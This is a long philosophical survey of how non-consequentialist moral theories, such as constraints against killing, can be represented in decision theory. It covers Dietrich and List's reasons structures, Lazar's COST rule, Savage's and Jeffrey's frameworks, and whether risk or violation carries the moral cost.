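It follows that EU(golf) ≥ EU(appointment), so you may golf rather than keep the appointment, which is impermissible in Kamm's case. No assignment of utilities to the three options avoids this result, even if we add probabilities to the case.

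Hedden reaches a similar conclusion in *Does MITE Make Right?*, which considers people who are unsure which moral theory is true. A popular proposal is that they should calculate each act's expected value under each theory, then average the results, weighted by how likely they think each theory is. Hedden argues that this cannot work for theories that distinguish acts beyond the call of duty from merely permissible ones, because they do not fit the expected value framework. He allows that different modifications of the framework might represent different theories, but thinks this would not help, because the averaging requires all the theories to be represented in one framework.

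A defender of Oddie and Milne could reply that golfing when you should be at an appointment is a different outcome from golfing when the alternative was a dangerous rescue. The two outcomes can then have different utilities, which removes the contradiction. This reply raises the question of how much of the choice situation an outcome may include.

### Describing theories by what they treat as relevant

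Dietrich and List represent a moral theory's verdicts as a function that takes any choice situation and returns the permissible options. They explain this function with a reasons structure, which specifies which properties are relevant in each situation and which sets of properties outweigh which others. An option is permissible if its set of relevant properties weighs at least as much as that of every available option.

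A property can depend on the option alone, the situation alone or both. Whether a meal is vegetarian depends only on the meal, but whether it is the most calorific on the menu also depends on the other meals. Dietrich and List call a theory consequentialist if the only properties it treats as relevant are those that depend on the option alone.

They illustrate this with a case from Sen, in which a polite dinner guest will not take the largest piece of cake. Offered a large, a medium and a small piece, he may take the medium or the small one. Offered only the medium and the small one, he must take the small one. No ranking of the three pieces fits both verdicts, since the medium piece would have to rank both level with the small one and below it. The verdicts are easy to explain if what matters is whether a piece is the largest on offer. That property depends on the alternatives, so politeness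 is a non-consequentialist norm in their sense. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing their framework, notes that politeness is not an intrinsic property of a biscuit.

Constraints can also depend on who is choosing. In an example from Bernard Williams, an army captain is about to kill ten innocent people but offers to spare nine if Jim kills one. Dietrich and List describe each option by the number of deaths and the identity of the killer, so Jim can choose "one death, killed by Jim" or "ten deaths, killed by the captain". A theory that only minimizes deaths treats the number as the relevant property and implies that Jim should accept. A deontological theory also treats as relevant whether the option involves a killing by the person choosing. "Ten deaths, killed by the captain" has this property when the captain chooses it but not when Jim does. Because the property depends on who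 is choosing, the theory is not consequentialist in Dietrich and List's sense.

| Theory | Relevant property | What the property depends on | Consequentialist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Total welfare | The option | Yes |
| Satisficing utilitarianism | Total welfare is at least 80 per cent of that of every alternative | The option and its alternatives | No |
| Entitlement satisfaction | How many people get the welfare they are entitled to | The option and what people are entitled to in the situation | No |
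| Constraint against killing | Whether the agent kills, as well as the number of deaths | The option and the agent | No |

Dreier and Portmore would count the last theory as consequentialist, because they allow consequentialists to treat facts about the agent as relevant. Part of this disagreement is verbal. If we consider only choices that Jim makes, whether he is the killer depends on the option alone, and Jim has an ordinary ranking. Dietrich and List make the same observation about a theory on which parents should count their own children's welfare double. But they point out that the wider definition still excludes politeness, because what is polite depends on the alternatives and not on the agent.

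A theory can be consequentialist in this sense without maximizing expected value, because counting only outcomes as relevant leaves open how to treat risk. Dietrich and List let the options be lotteries, so that an option's properties include facts about its probabilities. On one theory they consider, the right choice is the lottery with the highest expected welfare. On another, called maximin, it is the lottery whose worst possible result is best. Both theories count only a property of the lottery as relevant, so both are consequentialist. But maximin ranks a guaranteed welfare of 1 above a lottery that yields 100 with probability 0.999999 and 0 otherwise, and adding more nines would not change this. No utility function that increases with welfare gives this ranking for every such lottery.

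The framework also suggests how to deal with apparent circles like Kamm's. Dietrich and List take a case inspired by Larry Temkin, in which an agent can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. The total welfare of these options is 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 respectively. Someone may think that welfare should decide between the first two options and between the last two, but that letting the young person die to prevent very slight impairments would be disrespectful. Her pairwise choices then form a circle.

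Dietrich and List remove the circle by adding a property of being disrespectful, which the option of preventing slight impairments has only when curing the terminal illness is available. The weighing relation, now transitive, ranks every disrespectful option below every respectful one and otherwise ranks options by welfare. They call the resulting theory teleological, since it always selects the best option by some ordering, but not consequentialist, because disrespect depends on the alternatives. A similar property, such as neglecting a duty one could easily have fulfilled, would explain why golfing is wrong only when the appointment is an alternative. They also show that some sets of verdicts need an intransitive weighing relation if the list of properties is fixed, but are unsure whether many plausible moral theories are like this.

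### When a representation says something

If an outcome can include anything about the choice, representing a theory is trivial. Dietrich and List prove this by replacing each option with a pair consisting of the option and the situation in which the agent chooses it. The medium piece of cake when a larger one is available then forms a different pair from the medium piece when there is no larger one. Since each pair can occur in only one situation, we can rank the permissible pairs above the impermissible ones, but this ranking only restates the theory's original verdicts.

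Their own framework becomes trivial in the same way if the admissible properties include ones like "being the medium piece in this very situation". They therefore hold that we must decide which properties are admissible before we can usefully ask whether a theory has a representation. Call two options alike if they have the same admissible properties. By their theorem, a theory has a representation exactly when it satisfies the following condition. Your option must be right if, for each alternative available to you, there is some situation in which an option like yours is right and an option like that alternative is available.

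If size is the only admissible property, the norm against taking the largest piece of cake fails this test. Taking the medium piece is right when there is also a small and a large one, so it would also have to be right when there are only the small and medium pieces. But the norm forbids this, because the medium piece is then the largest. If we also admit the property of being the largest piece on offer, the norm passes, because the medium piece has different properties in the two situations. The test therefore rules out norms like this one only if we limit which properties are admissible.

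The same holds for theorems about expected utility. If an outcome can include the whole choice situation and the probabilities, we can fit any behaviour at all by giving every outcome of a permissible act a utility of 1 and every outcome of an impermissible act a utility of 0. Oddie and Milne's premise then rules out no theory, because changing the probability also changes the outcomes, so we can never compare two increases in the probability of the same outcome. Savage's and Jeffrey's theorems differ on whether an outcome can contain the act, but both require us to decide first what the agent's options and outcomes are.

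With a coarse description of outcomes, by contrast, the expected utility formula rules out many moral verdicts. Suppose the bridge case has only its original three outcomes, with utilities of 5, 0 and −995. The agent can wreck the bridge, with a risk of one in 1,000 to the sleeper, or shout a warning that has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the murderers and endangers nobody. Wrecking the bridge is worth 4 and shouting is worth 4.5, so she must shout. If the risk were only four in 10,000, wrecking the bridge would be worth 4.6 and she would have to wreck it. A theory that gave her different advice would need a finer description of the outcomes or a different rule for combining utilities with probabilities.

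### Which versions fit

Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, argued that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of non-consequentialist ethical theories, but that some variations fit less easily. On their view, decision theory is not exclusively consequentialist, but it is not necessarily neutral between ethical theories either.

One way to represent an absolute constraint, such as a rule that no benefit can ever justify a killing, is to give killing a utility of minus infinity. This works under certainty, but under risk, an act with any chance of killing someone, however small, also has an expected utility of minus infinity. Driving a friend to the airport becomes as bad as murder, and since nearly every act carries some such chance, the theory can no longer distinguish between most acts. Representing the constraint instead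 with a finite penalty and an upper limit on the value of lives saved avoids this problem.

Some virtue theories, which judge acts by the character they express, can also be represented as maximizing expected value. A theory that treats acting dishonestly as seriously bad can include the dishonesty in the outcome. But Nolan reports that Lewis thought there may be "dilemmas of virtue", in which a single virtue makes conflicting demands and no option meets them all. Expected utility maximization cannot represent such a dilemma, because in any finite set of options at least one has the highest expected utility and is therefore permissible. Dietrich and List's framework can represent it, because their weighing relation need not rank an option's properties at least as high as themselves, so even the only available option can be impermissible.

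Colyvan, Cox and Steele also doubted that a model with the right verdicts captures everything important about a non-consequentialist theory. Such a model may leave out the theory's motivation and the way its followers actually think. Dietrich and List's representation does better because it includes the properties that make an act right, although different sets of properties can still yield the same verdicts.

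### Lazar's approach without a theorem

Lazar supports combining decision theory with constraints but rejects the usual arguments for maximizing expected utility. Some decision theorists argue that it produces the most utility in the long run, but deontologists can't accept this justification because they hold that ends do not always justify means. They also can't rely on a representation theorem if their theories violate its axioms. Lazar therefore keeps only two principles and argues for them directly.

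He calls the first Ranking. It requires that reasons of one kind be roughly comparable, so that we can combine them into an overall level of support for an act in each state. The comparisons need not be precise, and reasons can strengthen or cancel one another instead of simply adding up. Ranking also does not require outcomes to have value. For example, we can ask how strongly reasons support starting a controlled burn if the weather changes without judging how good the outcome would be.

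The other principle, Linear Discounting, is that a reason should count in proportion to the probability of the state in which it applies. Wedgwood (2023), in *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics*, claims that some form of expected value is the only plausible answer anyone has found to how probabilities should guide action. Lazar finds Linear Discounting surprisingly hard to justify and offers two arguments for it.

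One argument against rules that ignore small probabilities is that their verdicts depend on how states are divided. Suppose a firefighter may disregard any state with a probability below 0.01, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the wind will turn and spread the fire to a town. If she treats this as one state, she must take it into account. If she divides it into ten states with different wind speeds, each with a probability of 0.005, she may ignore all ten. The argument works against thresholds, but it does not obviously affect a rule like Buchak's, which gives more weight to better or worse results according to where they rank among all the possible results. Lazar regards Buchak's rule as the most promising alternative to his own.

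Lazar also argues that we can get the same verdicts by adjusting utilities instead of probabilities, since halving the weight given to a state has the same effect as halving the utility of what happens in it. He proposes to start with linear weights and depart from them only for evidential reasons. Moral reasons belong in the utilities, including his own view that a killing is more wrongful the likelier it was. This keeps the two kinds of reason separate, but it also makes the principle difficult to test. If utilities can change with the probabilities, hardly any moral verdict could count against linear weighting, and the case for it depends on which theory explains the verdicts better.

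The part of standard decision theory that Lazar gives up is the rule that one must maximize. He explains why with three trolley cases:

- You may turn a trolley away from ten people and towards two.
- If you can stop only one of two trolleys, you may save your son from one of them and let the other kill ten people.
- You may not turn a trolley away from your son and towards two people.

On a single scale, saving ten people would be at least as important as not killing two, and saving your son at least as important as saving ten. So saving your son would be at least as important as not killing two, and you could turn the trolley towards them to save him. Lazar avoids this conclusion by arguing that a reason can be strong in justifying an act without being equally strong in requiring it. The reason to save ten people can justify killing two, but it cannot require you to let your son die, whereas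 the reason not to kill two people can require this.

He offers a rule called COST to show that a theory with this distinction can still use expected utility. It permits the act with the highest expected utility, counting both agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. It also permits an act if every better alternative either would impose unreasonable extra expected costs on the agent or is better only because of benefits to the agent.

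COST gives the verdicts in Kamm's case that no utility function could. Suppose the rescue has the highest expected utility, then the appointment, then golf. You may golf rather than attempt the rescue, because the rescue would cost you too much. You may not golf rather than keep the appointment, because keeping it is better and costs little. If all three options are available, you may attempt the rescue or keep the appointment. The ranking is transitive, and the pattern of permissions comes from the exception for costs.

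COST does not specify which costs are unreasonable. If you could save your son only by killing two people, his death would be an enormous cost to you, and COST forbids the killing only if we judge the reason against it strong enough to make that cost reasonable. A more general rule, which Lazar calls RJ, does not refer to personal cost. It permits an act if there are no requiring reasons against it, or if the justifying and requiring reasons for it together outweigh the requiring reasons against it, with all reasons weighted by probability. RJ fits more theories but gives less guidance, because it does not specify which reasons justify and which require.

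Many deontologists think it wrong to let someone die in order to cure headaches, however many headaches there are, and this belief is still hard to represent as maximizing expected value. Suppose a patient has a 10 per cent chance of dying if you treat other people's headaches instead of him. In the 90 per cent of cases where he would survive anyway, curing the headaches counts in full. With linear weighting, enough headaches will therefore outweigh the risk to his life, even though no number of them could outweigh his certain death. Lazar thinks a theory could avoid this result with an unusual account of how reasons weigh, or with a more complicated rule, but he also leaves open the possibility that deontologists should give up the belief.

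## Can an outcome contain the act that produced it?

Every ranking that represents a constraint depends on outcomes that include the agent's acts. In the bridge case, the −1000 belongs to an outcome in which the agent has killed someone. The examples so far have stated the probabilities, but an agent at a real bridge would have to judge for herself how likely it is that someone is asleep under it. Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey developed the two best-known theories of choices like this. Both derive an agent's probabilities and utilities from her preferences, but they disagree about what an act is. Savage treats an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world, which makes it hard to include the act in the outcome as well. Jeffrey treats an act as a proposition, which can be true or false in the same way as the proposition that it is raining.

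According to Encyclopedia.com's article *Decision Theory*, the usual set-up assumes that acts have value only as a means of producing consequences. Jean Hampton, in *Expected Utility Theory and Consequentialism* (1998), argued that expected utility theory fails because it is "too consequentialist" in structure. Including the act in the outcome formally satisfies the assumption, since killing is then bad because it produces an outcome in which one has killed. It is less clear that the theorems can work with such outcomes.

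### Savage's functions

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage started with a set of states and a set of consequences, his word for outcomes, and defined an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (Steele and Stefánsson 2025), going for a walk without an umbrella assigns "miserable wet stroll" to rain and "very comfortable stroll" to dry weather. Savage assumed that the agent has preferences over every such function, whether or not she could ever perform it. The functions include constant acts, which give the same consequence in every state, such as a miserable wet stroll in any weather.

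The theorem needs these extra functions to measure the agent's probabilities and utilities. To find out whether she thinks it more likely that someone is under the bridge than that a coin will land heads, we can offer her the same prize on either event and see which bet she takes. This works only if we can award the prize in every state and it is worth the same to her in each. To measure her utilities, we need to compare getting an outcome for sure with gambles on better and worse outcomes, and in Savage's theory getting an outcome for sure is a constant act.

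One of Savage's axioms, the one Steele and Stefánsson call State Neutrality, requires that learning the state does not change how the agent ranks outcomes. If the outcomes were only "five people saved" and "five people murdered", a constrained agent would violate it. She prefers the five to be saved if nobody is under the bridge, but not if saving them means killing someone asleep there. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the same difficulty with lemonade, which is better on hot days than on cold ones. The remedy is to describe outcomes more fully, as "I drink lemonade in hot weather" or "five people saved, and I have killed someone". The axiom therefore gives Savage's followers a reason of their own to include the act in the outcome. But the more the outcomes include, the fewer of Savage's functions from states to outcomes make sense.

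### Sixteen functions and two acts

The agent can wreck the bridge or hold back, and there either is or isn't someone under it. If an outcome includes both the act and the state, there are four possible outcomes. A function assigns one of these four to each of the two states, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 functions. Six of them show what the others are like:

| If nobody is under the bridge | If someone is under the bridge | What the function describes |
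|---|---|---|
| I wreck it, nobody there | I wreck it and kill the sleeper | Wrecking the bridge |
| I hold back, nobody there | I hold back, sleeper unharmed | Holding back |
| I wreck it, nobody there | I hold back, sleeper unharmed | Wrecking it only if it is empty |
| I hold back, nobody there | I wreck it and kill the sleeper | Wrecking it only if it is occupied |
| I wreck it, nobody there | I wreck it, nobody there | A constant act on which an occupied bridge is empty |
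| I wreck it and kill the sleeper | I wreck it and kill the sleeper | A constant act on which I kill a sleeper who does not exist |

Twelve of the sixteen functions assign to some state an outcome that could occur only in the other state. Of the remaining four, two are the agent's real options, and two make her act depend on whether someone is sleeping on the bridge, which she doesn't know. One of these has her wreck the bridge only if it is empty. If she carries it out by wrecking the bridge and someone is sleeping there, she kills the sleeper, yet the function assigns the outcome that she held back and harmed nobody. To rank this function, she would have to treat not having killed as a result of killing.

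Looking under the bridge before deciding would be a third act, with its own outcomes in which she has looked. Three acts and two states give six outcomes and 36 functions, of which three are real acts. Dividing the states more finely makes that proportion much smaller. With two acts and ten states there are 20 outcomes and 20¹⁰ functions, more than ten trillion, and Savage's theorem requires infinitely many states.

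The same trouble arises in choices that involve no moral constraints. In *Context-dependent Utilities*, Gaifman and Liu find it in two of Savage's own examples. In the first, a man has to finish an omelet his wife has started. She has already broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he doesn't know whether the sixth egg is rotten. The constant act for the outcome "six-egg omelet" would give him that omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten. In the second, a woman going on a picnic must choose between buying a tennis racquet and a bathing suit. Savage recommended outcomes such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racquet while the friends swim. A constant act would have to give her the enjoyment of the swim while she sat on the beach.

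Philosophers disagree about how much the nonsensical acts matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, some consider them the main problem with Savage's result, and James Joyce has discussed them in those terms. Dreier, whose version of consequentializing relies on detailed outcomes, has argued that they are not so important.

### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

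The economist Robert Aumann raised a related objection in his *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987. His example is a man whose gravely ill wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. Baccelli (2015) works out several versions of this example in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*.

In one version, Mr Smith thinks the operation has an even chance of success. Money is worth its face value to him if his wife lives, but if she dies he will become more cautious, and x dollars will be worth only √x. Someone who wants to know his beliefs offers him a choice between two bets. One pays if an event with probability 0.1 occurs, and this event can occur only if his wife lives. The other pays if the operation fails.

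- If the prize is $100, the bets are worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 and 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he bets on the event with probability 0.1.
- If the prize is $9, they are worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 = 1.5, so he bets on the operation's failing.

Mr Smith's bets seem to show that he changes his mind about which event is more likely when the prize changes. Savage's fourth axiom forbids this pattern, but neither his beliefs nor his caution is irrational. A constrained agent could mislead an observer in the same way. After she has wrecked the bridge, $100 may mean little to her if she has killed someone, and her bets on whether there was a sleeper would then understate how likely she thought a sleeper was.

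Savage replied that one may contemplate impossible acts. Mr Smith, for example, could consider an act that gives him his life with a healthy wife even in the state in which the operation kills her. This is impossible, as is getting the six-egg omelet in every state, but he can have some idea of what he would be getting. If a decision theorist only needs him to say how he would rank such an act, he may be able to answer.

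The reply helps a constrained agent much less. A miracle could perhaps bring a dead woman back to her husband, but no miracle could make it true that the agent both wrecked the bridge and held back. The function that requires this is contradictory, so there is nothing for the agent to contemplate. She could replace the contradictory outcome with something equally good or bad that could occur in either state, such as remorse from falsely believing she has killed. But most defenders of constraints care whether the agent has killed, not whether she feels as though she has. Gaifman and Liu consider similarly replacing each outcome with an equivalent sum of money, and object that the main attraction of Savage's system was its ability to evaluate things other than money.

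A more promising way to use Savage's reply is to treat the functions as imaginary lotteries over whole histories of the world. Each lottery gives one history if the bridge is empty and another if it is not, and the agent would only judge which lottery she prefers, not perform any of them. Most philosophers can make sense of this because they understand preferences as judgements, not as dispositions to choose. However, Savage wanted to measure beliefs and desires through choices, and nobody could ever offer the agent these lotteries. The −1000 would then depend on what she says about imaginary cases as well as on which risks she takes.

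Gaifman and Liu show that for problems with finitely many events, acts and consequences, two constant acts of unequal value are enough to assign utilities, a result also reported in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018). Suppose one constant act wins a modest prize and the other wins nothing. If the agent ranks a risky act between them, there is some event for which she is indifferent between the risky act and a bet that yields the prize if the event occurs. The probability of that event measures the utility of the risky act. This method assigns a utility to wrecking the bridge without requiring a constant act of killing.

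But their construction still joins acts together, so that an option can give one act's result if an event occurs and another's if it doesn't. This is harmless when she can observe the event beforehand, since she can toss a coin and wreck the bridge only if it lands heads. But she cannot wreck the bridge only if the sleeper is there, or only if he isn't, without looking. The result removes the need to imagine killing someone who isn't there, but it still includes some functions that she could not carry out.

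### Jeffrey's propositions

In Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, which philosophers often identify with sets of possible worlds. On that view, "It rains" is the set of worlds in which it rains, and "I wreck the bridge" is the set in which I wreck it. An act differs from other propositions only in that the agent can make it true.

A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the different ways in which it could be true, each weighted by its probability given that the proposition is true:

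Des(A) = Σ probability(way | A) × Des(way)

The agent might wreck the bridge with nobody there, which has a desirability of 5, or wreck it and kill a sleeper, which has a desirability of −995. If the probability of a sleeper given that she wrecks the bridge is one in 1,000, the desirability of wrecking it is 0.999 × 5 + 0.001 × (−995) = 4, the same as its expected utility in the earlier calculation. Holding back still has a desirability of 0.

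The theory needs no constant acts, because the agent never has to move an outcome into a state where it could not occur. Any selection of one or more of the same four combinations of act and state is a proposition, which is true if one of the selected combinations is the actual one. There are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 such selections. The theory leaves contradictions out of its ranking, but all 15 of these propositions could be true, even odd ones such as "either I wreck the bridge and kill the sleeper, or I hold back and nobody is there".

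"I kill someone" is also a proposition and has a desirability. Suppose that if the agent kills someone, there is a 90 per cent chance that she saves five others by doing so (desirability −995) and a 10 per cent chance that she saves nobody (−1000). The desirability of "I kill someone" is then 0.9 × (−995) + 0.1 × (−1000) = −995.5. The constraint can therefore be represented without a special kind of consequence for the penalty. Each agent can have her own desirability function, so "Hans kills" may rank much lower for Hans than for Jens.

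Conditional probabilities also make it easier to describe choices in which the act affects the state. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that someone is under the bridge now, but before wrecking it the agent must sound a siren that would drive away nine sleepers out of ten. Given that she wrecks the bridge, the probability that someone is still there is 0.1 per cent, so she may do it. Savage's theory requires states that her act cannot influence, so she would have to replace the state "someone is under the bridge" with "someone is there who would sleep through a siren".

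Steele and Stefánsson see a deeper problem in this requirement. Savage's central axiom, the Sure Thing Principle, requires an agent comparing two acts to ignore states in which they have the same outcome. The principle is plausible only if the acts don't change the probabilities of the states. But to choose such states, we must already know which ones the agent believes are independent of her acts, and the theorem was supposed to reveal her beliefs.

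The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory. The agent's preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and they must meet two further conditions:

- *Averaging.* If two propositions cannot both be true, the proposition that one or the other is true must rank between them, or level with them if they rank equally.
- *Impartiality* allows the theorem to compare probabilities. Suppose she is indifferent between two incompatible propositions, and adding some third possibility of a different desirability to each leaves her indifferent. She must then remain indifferent whatever third possibility we add, because her first answer suggests that she thinks the two equally probable.

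Averaging has considerable appeal. Jeffrey defended Impartiality only by saying that the theorem requires it and that we already find the theorem's conclusion plausible. Steele and Stefánsson think that a reasonable person would still satisfy Impartiality.

### What Jeffrey's theory costs

Bolker's theorem determines less than Savage's does. Unless an agent's preferences are unbounded, different pairs of probabilities and desirabilities can represent them, and which of two propositions is likelier may even depend on the pair. The following case shows how much this matters for a constraint. An agent considers three possibilities: a rescue without a killing, no rescue, and a killing.

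| | Rescue without a killing | No rescue | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description 1: probability | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Description 1: desirability | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Description 2: probability | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Description 2: desirability | 2/3 | 0 | −2 |

Both descriptions rank all seven combinations of these possibilities in the same order. "Rescue or no rescue", for instance, has a desirability of 1/3 in description 1 and 2/7 in description 2, and comes second in both. "Rescue or killing" has a desirability of 0 in both. The rankings still agree if the possibilities are divided further by coin tosses. In description 1, the agent thinks a killing is as likely as a clean rescue, and as bad as the rescue is good. In description 2, she thinks a killing is a third as likely as a clean rescue, and three times as bad as the rescue is good. Her preferences therefore cannot determine which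 description is right or how strong her constraint is.

Joyce considers this realistic, since he thinks we should not expect reasonable conditions on preferences to fix a person's beliefs. To get a unique answer, he suggests adding conditions on which propositions she considers more probable than others. Richard Bradley gets one by having her also rank conditional propositions, of the form "if A, then B". Both approaches require more information about the agent than her preferences between ordinary propositions, which may explain why economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory.

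Savage's advantage here is smaller than it looks, because his theorem gives unique probabilities only if we assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, explains that we can change the probabilities without changing any preference if we divide the utilities in each state by the factor by which we multiply its probability. Suppose the agent gives the sleeper a probability of 0.001 and the killing a utility of −995. We can instead say that she gives the sleeper a probability of 0.01 and the killing a utility of −99.5, if we also raise the utility of the harmless rescue from 5 to about 5.05. Wrecking the bridge has an expected utility of 4 on both descriptions, and she would accept the same bets on either. *State-Dependent Utilities*, by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, traces such differences to the choice of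 which acts to treat as constant.

Treating most outcomes as worth the same in every state is at least a natural convention. But the sleeper can be killed only in the state where there is a sleeper, so there is no second state to compare and the convention does not apply. Baccelli also shows that some agents whose probabilities and utilities both vary with their acts make exactly the choices that Savage's axioms require. Satisfying the axioms therefore does not show that an agent cares only about what her acts produce.

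Jeffrey also requires that any proposition can be divided into more specific ones. "I kill the sleeper" divides into "I kill the sleeper and a coin lands heads" and "I kill the sleeper and it lands tails", and so on without end. Savage needs a similar assumption about states, and the possibility of further coin tosses makes both assumptions fairly easy to accept. Jeffrey's theory therefore contains no complete histories of the world, such as the outcomes Lazar describes, because every outcome is a prospect that could still turn out in several ways.

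The agent must also assign probabilities to her own acts. To rank "either I wreck the bridge or I hold back", she averages 4 and 0, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to wreck it. Isaac Levi objected that such probabilities cannot be sensibly interpreted, while Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz argue that they are meaningful and often necessary for deliberation. Elliott, in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, agrees that people can have them, and argues that the issue creates serious difficulties for philosophers who use theorems like Savage's to justify or explain degrees of belief. Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein, in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025), object that Savage's agent has no beliefs about what she will do, although her acts are part of the world.

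Jeffrey's ranking includes only propositions with a probability above zero, which is awkward for people with firm constraints. If an agent is certain that she will never kill, "I kill someone" has no place in her ranking, so the theory cannot represent how bad she thinks killing is. She has to allow some chance that she will kill, though one in a billion is enough, because the desirability of an act does not depend on how likely she is to perform it.

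### Acts that are only evidence

In Jeffrey's formula, an act counts as better if good states are more probable given the act, even if the act does not cause them. Suppose a soldier cannot remember last night, when he may have killed an innocent person. He is considering asking for a transfer. The transfer would be worth 5 to him, and having killed someone is worth −1000. Soldiers who have killed are more likely to ask for transfers, so the probability that he killed someone is 0.1 given that he asks for one and 0.02 given that he doesn't.

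By Jeffrey's formula, asking for a transfer is worth 5 − 0.1 × 1000 = −95 and staying is worth −0.02 × 1000 = −20, so he should stay. But staying cannot change what happened last night or make him innocent. The formula measures how welcome the news of each act would be, and asking for a transfer would be bad news about his past.

Joyce's causal version of the theory (1999) keeps Jeffrey's propositions but weights each possibility by the probability it would have if the agent performed the act, ignoring what the act would indicate about things it cannot affect. Suppose the soldier thinks there is a one-in-four chance that he will ask for the transfer. His overall probability of having killed someone is then 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.04, and neither act would change it. The transfer is worth 5 − 40 = −35 and staying is worth −40, so he should ask for the transfer.

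Defenders of constraints have good reason to prefer the causal version, because a constraint forbids killing, not acquiring evidence that one has killed. Switching to causal weights does not require going back to Savage's outcomes. As Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein point out, the framework that describes an agent's beliefs and values is separate from the rule that selects an act, and one can state a causal rule within Jeffrey's framework. If we suppose that the agent wrecks the bridge and someone is there, then she kills him, so her act still has its disvalue. In the bridge case, her decision is not evidence about whether anyone is asleep there, so both rules give the same verdict.

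### What the axioms still exclude

Putting acts into outcomes makes Savage's axioms a much weaker test of real choices. If every outcome includes the particular act that led to it, two different acts never have the same outcome in any state. The Sure Thing Principle concerns acts with the same outcome in some states, so it never applies to a choice between two real acts. It constrains only preferences that involve functions from states to outcomes that match no real act. For finitely many real options, any complete and transitive ranking fits expected utility theory, because we can give all the outcomes of an act the same utility.

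The principle applies to real choices again if outcomes include only the type of act, such as whether the agent has killed someone, and not every detail of how she did it. Suppose she must choose between risky rescues whose results depend on which of 100 tickets someone draws:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | She kills one person | She saves five | She saves four |
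| B | She saves four | She saves four | She saves four |
| C | She kills one person | She saves five | She kills one person |
| D | She saves four | She saves four | She kills one person |

She might prefer B to A because only B guarantees that she will not kill anyone, but prefer C to D because she will probably kill someone either way and C may save five. The Sure Thing Principle rules out this pair of preferences. A and B have the same results for tickets 35–100, and so do C and D, so only the other tickets should matter. On those tickets, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. If killing someone has a utility of −1000 and each life saved has a utility of 1, B has a higher expected utility than A by 9.71, and D has a higher expected utility than C by the same amount.

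In Jeffrey's theory, the same preferences need not violate any axiom. "I kill someone after choosing A" and "I kill someone after choosing C" are different propositions, and the agent may think it worse to kill someone when she could have made sure of not doing so. However, Averaging excludes ranking an act above or below every way it could turn out. Suppose wrecking the bridge would save 2,000 people. On the earlier scale, wrecking it is worth 2,000 if nobody is there and 1,000 if the agent kills a sleeper, and both results are better than holding back. She must then prefer wrecking the bridge to holding back, whatever the probability of a sleeper. If she would kill a sleeper she knew was there to save the 2,000, but refuses to risk killing one when she isn't sure, she violates Averaging unless the chance she takes can itself make an outcome worse.

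Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, Jeffrey's exclude circular preferences and absolute constraints that forbid even the smallest chance of killing. What else they exclude depends on which differences between propositions may affect the agent's ranking. If killing after choosing A may rank below killing after choosing C, her choices among the four rescues are consistent. To call those choices irrational, we would need a limit, like the one John Broome has proposed, on which differences can justify a preference.

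## Is the bad thing the violation or the risk of it?

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone is asleep under the bridge, and she wrecks it anyway. Nobody is there, and the five people live. The utilities used so far give this outcome 5, the same as if she had known that the bridge was empty. But many people would say that she did something wrong and was lucky. To match that judgment, a ranking of outcomes has to count imposing the risk as bad, either as well as the violation or instead of it.

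### Three places for the cost

Let p again be the probability that someone is under the bridge. The cost of 1000 can fall in three places:

- *On the violation.* An outcome loses 1000 if the agent kills someone, and nothing otherwise.
- *On the risk.* Every outcome of wrecking the bridge loses 1000p, whether or not anyone is there.
- *On both.* Every outcome of wrecking the bridge loses 500p, and an outcome in which she kills someone loses a further 500.

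In the second scheme, the 1000p also covers the chance that the sleeper dies. We could instead count the death separately as a loss of 1 and assign a loss of 999p to the risk, which would give the same expected total.

All three schemes keep the expected utility of wrecking the bridge at 5 − 1000p, or −95 at a risk of 10 per cent, so they permit the same risks. The schemes disagree only about how good or bad things are once we know what happened:

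| Where the cost falls | 10% risk, nobody there | 10% risk, sleeper killed | 0.1% risk, sleeper killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the violation | 5 | −995 | −995 |
| On the risk | −95 | −95 | 4 |
| On both | −45 | −545 | −495.5 |

The first scheme ranks a reckless act that happens to kill nobody above holding back, which is worth 0. The second values a careful agent's killing at 4, almost as high as a rescue in which nobody dies. On that scheme, if an agent has just wrecked the bridge and doesn't yet know whether anyone was on it, her only reason to hope that it was empty is the one any bystander has, that one more person would be alive. The third scheme avoids both results, but its equal split between risk and violation is arbitrary, and we cannot determine from the agent's choices whether it should be 500 and 500 or 900 and 100.

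### Costs that are not proportional to the risk

The three schemes lead to the same choices only because the penalty for the risk is proportional to p. If the penalty were 1000p² instead, an act with a 10 per cent chance of killing would carry a penalty of 10. Ten acts with a 1 per cent chance each would carry a penalty of 0.1 apiece, or 1 in total, although together they are almost as likely to kill someone. With a proportional penalty, the total is about 100 in both cases.

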